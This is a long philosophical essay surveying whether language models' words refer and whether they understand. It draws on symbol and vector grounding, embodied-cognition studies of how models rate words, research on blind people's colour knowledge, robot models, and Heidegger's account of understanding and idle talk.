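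Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the answer depends on how much the intention has to contain. It can't be an intention to refer to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, because then Luke would have referred to Gödel. It also can't require thoughts about reference and speech communities, because small children refer to things without having such thoughts. That leaves an implicit intention to use the word as other people do, which Luke has and ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models have it, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

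They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages composed from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!", and most people would accept that he can also refer to Peano. This is a good reason to think isolation doesn't prevent reference. But it doesn't help with intentions, because Izzy plainly wants to get out, and whether a model wants or intends anything is in dispute.

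Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that models belong to our speech community, but hold that models' words refer anyway. A model copies individual words from human text and combines them in ways that depend on whether that text made sense, so the words keep the meaning people gave them. The words of the leaflet about the tap refer to washers in much the same way, although a leaflet has no intentions. If that is enough for reference, a model's words very probably refer, but only in the modest sense that the leaflet's do.

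### The vector grounding problem

Harnad was writing about programs that handle symbols, whereas language models compute with vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that vectors have the same problem, since a list of numbers, like a Chinese character, still has to be connected to washers somehow. They also find that people use "grounding" in five different senses.

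| Kind of grounding | What it would link "washer" to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Washers themselves |
| Sensorimotor | Sights, sensations and movements stored in the same system, such as the feel of rubber |
| Relational | Other words, such as "ring", "seal" and "tap" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "washer", once the two have checked that they mean the same part |
| Epistemic | A store of facts, such as a database of plumbing parts |

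"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding connects representations to the world, because the other kinds link representations to more representations. It includes even sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution, among these other kinds, since a stored image of a washer also needs something to make it an image of a washer. Harnad could answer that real washers caused the image, but then the causal link does the grounding, and that link might not have to run through the senses.

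Coelho Mollo and Millière base their account of that link on theories of how brain states come to be about things. The account has two parts, information and function. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Function depends on history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it. In the same way, certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of signalling edges. Having a function makes error possible. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke doesn't have the function of signalling fire, but a cell that fires when there is no edge has misrepresented the scene.

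A text-only model gets its information about washers only from what people have written. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on equally indirect links and are still about uranium.

Function is harder to establish, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token. If a web page claims that washers are made of cheese, then "cheese" is the correct prediction. Training on human preferences adds another standard. If raters always choose the more accurate of two answers, training strengthens whichever inner states led to accurate answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. The model can still make mistakes, as an edge cell can, and its false statements about washers would misrepresent washers.

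The argument's weak point is its reliance on raters, who reward what they believe. A rater who knows nothing about taps may prefer a false answer that reads well to a true one that is awkwardly worded. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the argument to domains where the training stressed factual accuracy. It is most convincing where answers can be checked without relying on opinion, as when someone runs a repaired sales program to see whether it prints the right total.

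In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) thinks that this kind of training controls a model's outputs without changing its inner representations much, and notes that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. Jumbly Grindrod likewise finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should decide whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model impressive and what makes its states meaningful are separate questions. Selection can also preserve a trait without altering it, so a state might gain a function while changing little.

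They argue more tentatively that pretraining could be enough in some domains. People can describe one situation in a huge number of ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. They cite a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, whose inner states tracked the position on the board.

Søgaard objects that this account gives too much importance to history. If a pretrained model were so good that preference training changed none of its weights, the models before and after training would be identical, but the words of only one of them might refer. If people then copied both, some copies on a download site would have meaningful words and others would not, depending on which model they came from, which Søgaard finds absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept consequences of this kind. They hold that if an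 untrained model's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained one, its states would not be about anything until it had learned something.

History does sometimes make such a difference. A forged banknote is still a forgery, even if it matches a real one exactly. But it will buy just as much until somebody finds out, and the two models would likewise give identical advice about a tap. So if only one of them refers to washers, reference isn't what makes the advice good.

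### Images, robots and tools

Robert Wright's answer to Searle appealed to models that take images as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that whether images help a model's words refer depends on how the model is trained. CLIP, a model from 2021, was trained only to match pictures with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its internal states have the function of tracking anything beyond those matches. Other systems attach an image processor to an already trained language model whose weights stay fixed. Such a system inherits any ability to refer from the language model.

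They say much the same about robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. The developers didn't train that model on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to a robot doesn't help its words refer to things. RT-2's developers, by contrast, trained the model itself to produce robot actions that achieve goals, which plausibly selects for inner states that track the objects the robot handles.

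The same reasoning applies to an agent that repairs a sales program. Giving an already trained model an editor and a way to run programs would do little to help its words refer to things, although Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a model can pick up a task with real-world standards from examples in its input. Training the model on whether its repairs worked would do more. A Kripkean externalist might add that tools extend the causal chain between a name and its bearer. A file that the shopkeeper named yesterday appears in no training text, but the agent can pick up the name from a list of her files, much as Luke picked up "Peano" from a single sentence.

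### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world. Someone with a grasp of the former knows that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. He finds five positions in the literature:

- Language models handle syntax and have no semantics. He attributes this to Searle and to Bender and Koller.
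- They have inferential semantics, but their words don't refer.
- They have both, because the arrangement of concepts inside them resembles the arrangement of things in the world.
- They have both, because they belong to chains of communication, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest.
- They have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained on human feedback can also refer. He places Coelho Mollo and Millière here, although their argument about pretraining makes this a loose fit.

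Søgaard thinks that few people really hold the pure syntax view, because they would have to say that models had memorised every inference they make. His evidence for reference comes from experiments that align one set of vectors with another. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the vectors of two languages, without using any translations. This works because the vector for "dog" is positioned relative to other English words much as the vector for "Hund" is relative to other German words. Others have found simple mappings between the vectors of language models and those of models trained on images. Søgaard argues that none of this would be possible if language models had learned only syntax and inference.

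The evidence is weaker than it looks, because matching English with German links words only to other words, and matching words with an image model links them only to another machine's representations. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning, neither connects words to things in the world. Søgaard claims only "weak" referential semantics, meaning reference to some representation of the world, and adds that people generally don't have direct access to the world either.

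He also thinks that chains of communication are too easy to join. A model that had learned only that full stops often come before capital letters would still have a causal connection to the people who wrote its training text. Similarly, two models might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it associates slamming with doors and the other because it associates Benny with doors. The chain gives no reason to say that the first understands better. This is a good objection to chains as an account of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen offered them as an account of reference, and Luke can refer to Peano without understanding much about him.

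Søgaard holds that language models, whether or not they are chatbots, have both inferential and referential semantics, and that reference has both inner and outer causes. Colour words might get their reference mainly from inner structure, and proper names from chains of communication. He calls this combination the more plausible view, but admits that his reasons for choosing between chains and inner structure are not strong. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also combines inner and outer causes. It argues that if a model's words refer at all, they do so because human referring has left traces in language and training has turned these traces into stable numerical relations.

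### What reference would show about the tap

If "washer" refers to washers when a text-only model produces it, then the model's advice is true or false, unlike the ants' tracks. The sentence "The washer goes in the spout," for example, would be a false statement about washers. This would remove one reason for denying that the model understands the repair, namely that its words aren't about anything.

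Even if a model's words about repairing a dripping tap refer to real things, that doesn't show that the model understands the repair. A householder who overhears a plumber say "ballcock" can ask what a ballcock costs without knowing what it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw no conclusion about understanding, and they note that the brain cells that represent edges don't understand edges. Someone who understands the tap can explain why it might still drip with a new washer, but a speaker can refer to the tap and the washer without being able to explain this.

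If the model's words don't refer, whether it can still understand depends on one's view of meaning. Someone who thinks that understanding a tap requires thoughts about taps will say the model doesn't understand taps, however good its answers are. An inferentialist, who thinks a sentence's meaning lies in what supports it and what follows from it, can still credit the model with a good deal of understanding.

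A person can also refer to washers without being able to pick one out of a tray of parts. Similarly, people who can't tell elms from beeches can refer to both, but they might cut down a beech when asked to cut down an elm.

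## Embodied cognition and the evidence from text-trained models

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and what it does. People can pick a washer out of a tray by sight or touch, but a text-only model has neither sense, and supporters of the view believe this limits much more than its ability to sort parts. The term covers three different claims, and a robot could satisfy one but not the others.

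### Simulation, skill and survival

The psychologists Lawrence Barsalou and Arthur Glenberg hold that people store concepts partly in the brain systems they use to perceive and act. When a plumber reads "unscrew the valve", her brain partly re-creates the sight of a valve and the movement of turning it. Psychologists call this simulation. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* summarises the evidence that language about actions activates the motor cortex, which controls movement, and makes matching actions easier, and that language about colour or motion activates visual areas.

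This activity might be a by-product, just as some people's lips move when they read silently. Brain damage gives better evidence. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) cites a patient with damage to an area involved in hearing who had more trouble with words related to sound than with other words. This suggests that simulation helps people understand some words, but not that it is necessary for understanding them.

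In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty illustrates skill with the example of a blind man who is used to walking with a stick. The man feels the kerb at the end of the stick, rather than inferring it from the pressure in his palm. Alva Noë developed a similar idea in *Action in Perception* (2004), arguing that a tomato looks solid, although we see only its front, because we have a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if we moved. A skilled plumber can likewise feel through her spanner that a stuck nut is about to give, and reading a description of that feeling doesn't give anyone the skill. Hubert Dreyfus based much of his critique of AI on skills like hers.

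Enactive theorists make the strongest claim. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argue that living things "enact" the world they experience through their own activity. *On the Bodily Basis of Human Cognition* discusses an example from the book, a painter who lost his colour vision. He could no longer do some things he used to, but he eventually adapted and came to experience a different world. Later enactivists, including Ezequiel Di Paolo, tie meaning to survival. Sugar counts as food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. Similarly, a dripping tap is a nuisance only to a creature that can lose sleep, or run short of water or money.

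A robot that mended taps might satisfy the simulation view if it used the same internal states to process the words "turn the valve" and to control the turning. It would satisfy much of the skill view if it adjusted its grip as the nut resisted, although Merleau-Ponty was describing experience as well as behaviour. (Searle would have been unmoved by either, since he thought a robot's computer would still only be handling symbols.)

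The robot wouldn't satisfy the enactive view, because it doesn't have to keep itself alive. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, distinguish external embodiment (interaction with the world) from internal embodiment (bodily states and drives). They want developers to model both. A developer could, for instance, give the robot a number that falls as its battery runs down and train it to keep the number high. Enactivists would probably reply that the goal still comes from the developer.

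### The talking library and the empty glove

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the enactive view to the question of whether a language model is an autonomous agent. Such an agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings. This takes much more than running in a loop with tools. The paper concludes that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third. If a model's wrong advice about the tap floods the householder's kitchen, the model is unaffected.

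Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model a "library-that-talks", but they don't mean to belittle it, and they criticise people who dismiss language models as simple statistical processors. On their account, a model can carry out purposeful tasks, but the purpose isn't its own. For example, an agent may spend an hour repairing a sales program without help, but it starts because somebody told it to.

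This leaves unexplained how a system with no body can write so well about what bodies do and feel. *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, begins with an answer that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, generated to a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. The answer describes unusual anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus.

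Their explanation is that people's experience shapes how they use language, which leaves patterns in what they write. They compare language to a glove that has taken the shape of the hands inside it. Each speaker moves the glove with a hand, while a language model moves it electronically with no hand inside. For example, leaflets warn against overtightening a tap because people have cracked fittings that way, and a model trained on the leaflets can produce the warning at the right moment without ever having used a spanner.

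Durt and colleagues reject Bender and Koller's sharp distinction between form and meaning. They think text reflects only part of how people use words, because much of that use is never written down. They also see no reason to expect that models will stop improving. But they deny that models understand anything, because they think patterns in human language explain the output better than understanding does.

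The explanation that a language model learns from patterns human experience has left in language is a good one, but it doesn't rule out understanding. A child who has never seen a volcano can come to understand a good deal about volcanoes from patterns that other people's experience has left in language. Durt and colleagues could answer that the child, unlike the model, is alive and has experience of her own. In that case, their denial that the model understands rests on its lack of life and experience, and the fact that it learned from patterns does little to support it.

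### How models rate words

If bodies contribute something to concepts that text leaves out, models should differ most from people on sensing and moving. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 4,442 English words, using ratings from two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on general dimensions, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts.

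Xu and colleagues gave four models almost the same instructions. For each dimension, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
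| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models did worst on movement, as embodied theories would predict. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be because people seldom describe movements in words, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. But GPT-4 still did fairly well. One of its two successes on movement was for actions of the hand and arm, the dimension closest to mending taps, where it agreed with individual people better than they agreed with each other.

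It's less clear what adding images changed. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports how closely the models' ratings of words correlated with people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the model and people put the words in the same order, and 0 means no relation. On the visual dimension, the correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For actions of the foot and leg, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. In the 2025 paper, how strongly a dimension was linked with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but about 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

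That pattern fits the idea that images helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images, a limitation acknowledged in the 2025 paper. Gemini had trained on images and still fell short on every sensory dimension. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so images don't seem necessary for scores like GPT-4's, though they may have helped it.

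When the researchers asked how much "you" experience something through the senses, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience it instead. The reworded question tests what a model knows about human experience, and a system could know a lot about that without having any experience itself.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that most of the gap between a model's sensorimotor ratings and people's can close without giving the model any new senses. They tested whether words that got similar ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, also got similar ratings from people. The correlation was 0.192. After further training on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, it rose to 0.724 on an evaluation set of 1,572 words. Training on Dutch ratings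 raised the English score to 0.577.

This improvement may be narrower than it looks. When Wu and colleagues trained the model in a question-and-answer format instead, its ratings did not improve on 5 of the 11 dimensions. The successful training might have taught the model more about how people fill in rating scales than about smells and movements. But if a few thousand ratings can produce human-like scores, low scores before that training are poor evidence that a system needs a body.

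A subtler difference appears when models are not asked about the senses directly. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that 21 models generated for abstract concepts with those people gave in two earlier experiments, and finds a large and consistent gap. Yet it also finds features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life. Models may therefore hold some of this information without drawing on it as people do.

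### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind understand, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to a National Eye Institute (2021) summary of *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021). Blind and sighted people also draw similar conclusions about the colours of objects that are new to them, based on what kind of thing the object is. Emma Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society, says that blind people almost certainly get this knowledge from language. The findings contradict John Locke's view that someone born blind could learn that marigolds are yellow without ever understanding what colour is.

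Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps. In earlier studies that Speed and colleagues review, blind people knew that orange is more like yellow than like green, and most could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables. But they didn't use colour when sorting fruit and vegetables into groups. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

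Speed and colleagues' own experiment is the closest human counterpart to the tests on models. They had 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rate 100 nouns from 0 to 5 on six senses. They too asked how much "people" experience each thing, because they expected blind participants to answer 0 for vision if asked about themselves. The blind group's average rating for vision was 4.09 and the sighted group's was 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. The blind group's average for touch was higher, at 3.35 compared with 2.74.

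The two groups agreed less about vision, where their average ratings had a correlation of 0.55, than about touch (0.93) or smell (0.94). For example, blind participants rated perfume 2.12 for vision and sighted participants rated it 3.47, perhaps because the blind participants had less idea of what the bottles look like. GPT-4's correlation for vision was higher than 0.55, but the tests used different words and raters, so the figures don't justify ranking GPT-4 above the blind participants. The blind participants' ratings show that a person can disagree with sighted people about how visual perfume is and still understand perfume.

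Blind people can touch, smell and move around, which a text-only model cannot do. The higher ratings for touch suggest that they use one sense to make up for another. Their knowledge of colour shows that people can learn about it without sight, but not that a learner could do so without any senses. Learning from language alone is at least very inefficient. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

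### Robots

A robot could supply movement and several of the missing senses. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction such as "open the tap" and output motor commands. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that RT-2, an early model of this kind, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. RT-2 had also learned from text and images on the web, so part of its skill came from material that people had produced.

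*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) investigates what distinguishes the more successful robot models. For each recorded episode of a robot at work, it identifies the episodes whose sensory input a model represents most similarly and the episodes with the most similar movements, then measures how much the two sets overlap. Models with more overlap tended to succeed more often at handling objects, and overlap predicted success better than a model's score on questions about pictures.

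This fits the skill view quite well, since the overlap between seeing and moving predicted success better than the ability to answer questions did. But the overlap measured in vision-language models before they were trained to control robots was also related to how well the resulting robot models performed. Some models are apparently organised in a way that suits action before they have controlled a body. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that the overlap causes success. Barandiaran and Almendros think it is too early to judge whether putting these models into robots will work.

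### Which targets need a body

In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Sean Trott sets out the inference that makes these studies interesting. If human-like understanding depends crucially on having a body, then models trained on text alone can't understand language, at least in the way that people do. That qualification matters because differences in word ratings might show that a model understands smells differently from people, or less well, but they don't show that it understands nothing. The perfume ratings don't show this about blind people either.

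A more plausible conclusion is that lacking a body limits which things a system can understand. Even in people, one sense doesn't always supply what another would. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who gained useful sight after treatment. They could tell objects apart by looking, but they couldn't match what they saw to objects they already knew. Before the treatment, they understood the objects but didn't know how they looked.

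A text-only model might therefore understand why water gets past a worn washer and what closing the stopcock does, but have little grasp of how a nut feels when it is tight enough. That gap would matter a lot for a plumber but little for someone who explains over the phone what has gone wrong. Repairing the sales program takes hardly any sensory knowledge, so the simulation and skill views give little reason to deny that an agent understands the repair it makes there.

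The enactive view holds that nothing means anything to a system that isn't alive. Word ratings and robot trials can't settle whether that is true. Enactivists can explain why things matter to living creatures, and they are probably right that nothing matters to today's models in that way. But they still need to explain why a system must have something to lose before it can understand how a washer seals a pipe. Their case is stronger for other tasks, such as judging whether a drip at midnight is bad enough to wake the landlord.

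## Heidegger on understanding, interpretation and talk

Someone wondering whether a dripping tap is worth waking the landlord for at midnight needs to be familiar with landlords and tenants, and with what people can reasonably ask of each other at that hour, as well as having a body that can lose sleep. In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger made this kind of familiarity the basis of all understanding. He focuses on the purposes and roles that make something a tap, a tool or a nuisance. He says very little about the body, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* counts as a weakness of the book.

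Heidegger calls a human being "Dasein", an ordinary German word for "existence". He uses the term because he is interested in people as beings who understand what it is for things, themselves included, to be, rather than in their biology or psychology. He leaves open whether other kinds of beings might exist in the same way, so his account doesn't exclude machines just because they aren't human, but a machine would have to meet a demanding standard.

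### Tools in use and tools looked at

A person who opens a door uses the latch without thinking about it. Heidegger holds that most of life is like this, and that philosophers go wrong when they start from objects people observe instead of things people use (section 15). A hammer in use is "ready-to-hand". The carpenter attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer. If she puts it down and examines it, she finds something "present-at-hand", an object with a weight and a shape. Examining it, however closely, won't show her what hammers are for. Hammering has its own kind of sight, which Heidegger calls circumspection and which guides her hand without any theory of hammers. He also denies that people first see a neutral lump of steel and then add a use to it.

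Heidegger says that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as a single piece of equipment. A pen belongs with ink, paper, a table and a lamp, and each is there "in order to" do something. In the tap example, the householder uses a spanner to loosen the valve. She loosens the valve to change the washer, changes the washer to stop the drip, and stops the drip to keep the floor dry, so that the kitchen stays fit to cook in. The chain ends in what Heidegger calls a "for the sake of which" (section 18), a way of being a person that isn't a means to anything further. In this case, that might mean being someone who looks after a home.

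The chain is part of a web, because every item in it has other connections, many of them to people. A factory made the washer in a standard size for customers its workers would never meet. The householder might be mending the tap for a tenant. Heidegger calls this whole web of tools, purposes and roles the "world". A complete list of the physical objects in the kitchen would include a steel spanner and a rubber ring, but not the connection between them.

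While the tap works, the householder notices none of this. Section 16 describes how faults bring it to her attention. A dripping tap becomes conspicuous. If she can't find the spanner, she realises what she needed it for and what she needed it with, and the tools she does have only seem in the way. If guests are due in an hour, the drip is an obstacle she has to deal with first. In each case, something interrupts a connection she relied on, and she now sees that connection explicitly.

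If Heidegger is right that people notice their tools mainly when something goes wrong, the text used to train language models will contain a lot about faults and little about smooth, skilled use. Xu and colleagues suggested that models are poor at rating how strongly words relate to movement because people seldom describe movements, and Heidegger offers a reason for that. But people also spell out how things are connected when they write about faults, so a plumbing forum is quite a good record of what washers have to do with floors and landlords.

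### From understanding to assertion

To understand something can mean being able to manage it, as when someone understands engines. Heidegger mentions this usage in section 31, but he thinks people are most basically competent at existing, not at any particular job. To understand is to "project" onto possibilities, which doesn't mean making a plan. A householder who understands her tap sees it as something she could mend, ignore or report. She thereby also understands herself as someone who could look after her home or neglect it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of chess, a minimal understanding covers how each piece can move, and a richer one covers how a capture might weaken a row of pawns or how an opponent is likely to respond to castling.

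Understanding always comes with a mood, because moods reveal how things matter. To a frightened person, things stand out as threats or as protection. Even scientists need a calm mood to look at things in a detached way. The householder hears an annoying drip from the start, rather than detecting a neutral sound and then deciding to be annoyed by it.

In section 32, Heidegger describes interpretation as working out the possibilities that understanding has opened up. To interpret something is to take it as something, such as a door, a bridge or the right tool for a nut. This doesn't require words, since Heidegger counts repairing and improving things as interpretation. A plumber who passes over the screwdriver and picks up the spanner has already interpreted the spanner as the tool for the job. She comes to the tap with a sense of how the plumbing fits together, an interest in the leak, and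 concepts such as "valve seat" that she is ready to apply. Heidegger thinks all interpretation requires some such preparation.

Assertion comes later (section 33). Hooke (2023), in *Martin Heidegger's Concept of Understanding (Verstehen)*, distinguishes two kinds of assertion. "This hammer is not the right tool for the job" expresses a difficulty someone has met in her work, while "the hammer is heavy" assigns a property to an object. Similarly, a plumber might say that a washer is too small for this valve, or that it is 12 millimetres across. In either case, she points out something she could already identify. According to Heidegger, the assertion only puts into words an "as" that was already there.

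In section 34, Heidegger treats discourse as just as basic as understanding and mood, not as a further step after assertion. His translators say that discourse "articulates" what is intelligible, meaning that it divides it into significant parts, as joints divide a limb, and not that it puts it into words. A plumber who can feel the difference between a stiff nut and a seized one has made such a division even if she can't describe it. Heidegger holds that language depends on discourse, and his main example of discourse without words is the call of conscience. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks his attempt to separate discourse from language is doomed. If she is right, language is part of understanding at the most basic level, and a system trained on language may have acquired more understanding than Heidegger's account allows.

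If Heidegger's order is right, putting a task into words presupposes understanding it. When the householder says the washer is worn, she expresses something she could already see because she deals with taps as things that ought to hold water back. A text-only model can produce the same sentence without having dealt with a tap. A Heideggerian will probably conclude that the model hasn't asserted anything, and that the sentence means something only to readers, who have used taps. Heidegger says in section 32 that only Dasein can be meaningful or meaningless.

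However, that remark follows from his definition of meaning, and he arrived at his order of dependence by describing human life. He may be right that people can assert things only because they already understand them, but this doesn't show that anything else that makes assertions must understand them first. People have written down many of their interpretations, including what most things are for, and a model might recover some of them from the text. A Heideggerian could reply that "what it is for" makes sense only to someone who has purposes. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because it doesn't follow from the order in which people come to make assertions.

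Heidegger admits that his account of interpretation is circular, since anyone who interprets a thing must already understand it to some extent. He thinks this circularity is unavoidable and not a defect. The householder began to understand taps by using them. Harnad's learner also faces a circle, but her Chinese-Chinese dictionary leads only from words to other words, and she has no way to begin understanding any of them.

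### Idle talk

People often talk about things they have never dealt with. Heidegger calls this idle talk (section 35) and describes it as "the possibility of understanding everything without previously making the thing one's own". For example, someone who has never opened a tap hears that a neighbour's is dripping and says, "It'll be the washer," because that is what one says about dripping taps. Heidegger calls this impersonal "one" *das Man*, which English translators render as "the they" or "the anyone". An essay in Commonweal explains idle talk as average, everyday language that doesn't belong to any individual expressing herself.

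Heidegger doesn't think people could do without *das Man*. Loyola Cortés (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y comprensión*, points out that it passes on the practices that let people get around in the world, such as how to greet someone and what not to say. Most of these practices are implicit in what people do rather than set out as rules.

Much of this description fits a language model. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people say next, which is close to learning what one says. The model's advice on taps comes from no one in particular, and it can talk about almost any subject without having dealt with it.

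The comparison with idle talk is less convincing for a good model. Idle talk is levelled down so that anyone can follow it, and people who rely on it lose the ability to recognise fine differences between situations. A good model may ask whether the tap has a washer or ceramic discs and change its advice accordingly, which the neighbour who says "It'll be the washer" probably couldn't do.

A deeper problem is that only a being that can understand things can engage in idle talk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as what discourse becomes when it degrades. The neighbour could go and look at the tap, and even if she doesn't, she has a sink of her own and knows what a wet floor is like. Heidegger would call her understanding inauthentic, because it follows what anyone would think and she hasn't made it her own, but it is still understanding. A model's output could be idle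 talk only if the model had a world. If it has none, the term applies better to what people do with the output. A householder who passes on a chatbot's advice without ever having looked under a sink is engaging in idle talk.

### Heideggerian readings of language models

In *Large language models and M. Heidegger's philosophy of language*, Repin (2025) argues that models cannot generate authentic meaning because they lack the structure of human existence, which includes being in a world, caring about one's own being, and living with the prospect of one's own death. More data and computing power wouldn't provide this structure. Repin also draws on Heidegger's later criticism that modern technology turns everything into a resource for calculation, and thinks language models do this to language.

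The word "authentic" weakens this argument, because Heidegger thinks people spend most of their lives in the inauthentic mode. A failure to generate authentic meaning therefore wouldn't distinguish a model from people making small talk. Repin needs to show that models lack even everyday understanding. Their lack of a world would show this, if Heidegger is right about what understanding requires, but it's less clear how the prospect of death contributes to understanding an object such as a washer.

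Loyola Cortés is more favourable to today's systems. He follows Hubert Dreyfus in contrasting neural networks with older AI programs, which applied explicit rules to separate, well-defined symbols. Language models are more holistic because they relate words to whole sentences and even to writing styles, and a change in one variable can affect everything else. Loyola Cortés thinks this brings them closer to Heidegger's picture of understanding, although a machine still isn't in a world as people are.

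For language models, he turns to Heidegger's view of language after *Being and Time*. Heidegger came to hold that language helps form the world a community lives in, rather than merely expressing what people have already understood in other ways. This later view suits a system whose only material is language much better than the earlier one does. A blog post, *Large language models and the human mind* (2023), relates language models to Heidegger's thesis that genuine thinking means listening to what language has to say. It describes the premise of language models, that processing language is a promising way to produce thoughts, as an "ontic reduction" of that thesis. That is, the premise turns a claim about what thinking is into a claim about what certain things can do.

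Section 17 of *Being and Time* gives a reason to be careful with the argument from holism. Heidegger says there that references are only one kind of relation, and that relations are so formal that one can find them in any context. He uses "reference" for the way one piece of equipment directs its user to another, not for the link between a word and a thing. In a model's vector space, "spanner" is probably close to "nut". That is a relation, but it doesn't show that the model has anything like the connection that leads a plumber from a stuck nut to her toolbox.

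*Being-in-the-World-Model*, a post on the Millerman School's Substack, claims more for language models than Loyola Cortés does. Many people in AI expect understanding to come from "world models", systems that learn how physical scenes change. Examples are Google DeepMind's Genie series and the JEPA approach of the computer scientist Yann LeCun. The post argues that this expectation is almost exactly backwards, because world models simulate things within a world, while language models, even if they mostly produce idle talk, work with the medium in which people express the world as a whole of meaning.

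The post is right that a system that predicts the path of every drop from a tap may contain nothing about why a tenant would ring her landlord, while ordinary writing about taps is full of such reasons. But a system can learn from what people say about their world without having a world itself. The post also relies on Heidegger's later description of language as "the house of Being", whereas *Being and Time* gives language a lesser role.

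The post also raises the possibility, as a question rather than a finding, that something like mood may be at work in language models, because their reasoning changes when a prompt expresses stress or urgency. A simpler explanation is that people write differently under stress and models have learned from their writing. For Heidegger, moods reveal how things matter to whoever has them, and a change in a model's reasoning doesn't show that anything matters to the model.

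### Was Heidegger a pragmatist?

Readers of Heidegger also disagree about what he meant by understanding. Hooke attributes a pragmatist reading to Mark Okrent, Hubert Dreyfus and others. On this reading, understanding is practical skill, and the knowledge people can state depends on it, much as Ryle thought. Okrent ties evidence to whether people can recognise a purposeful activity as successful or unsuccessful. Carl Friedrich Gethmann, who reads Heidegger in a similar way, holds that an action that works has a truth of its own, even if nobody puts it into words. He says this truth relates to a proposition as a key relates to a lock. We find out whether the key fits by turning it, not by talking about it.

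Hooke objects that this makes understanding a matter of getting results, which is also what AI developers aim for. His main example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that defeated a champion Go player in 2016. It had improved by playing against itself, and some of its winning moves baffled human experts. Hooke argues that if understanding is flexible and successful coping, AlphaGo has it. He concedes that machines still lack physical dexterity but expects further progress to remove such exceptions.

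He also thinks the pragmatists misread section 31. Heidegger mentions "being able to manage something" there only as an ordinary sense of "understanding", and then says the competence he means is over "Being as existing". Other scholars take a middle position. They accept that the way a skilled person sees her situation is perhaps the best example of understanding, but define understanding as seeing things in terms of their possibilities.

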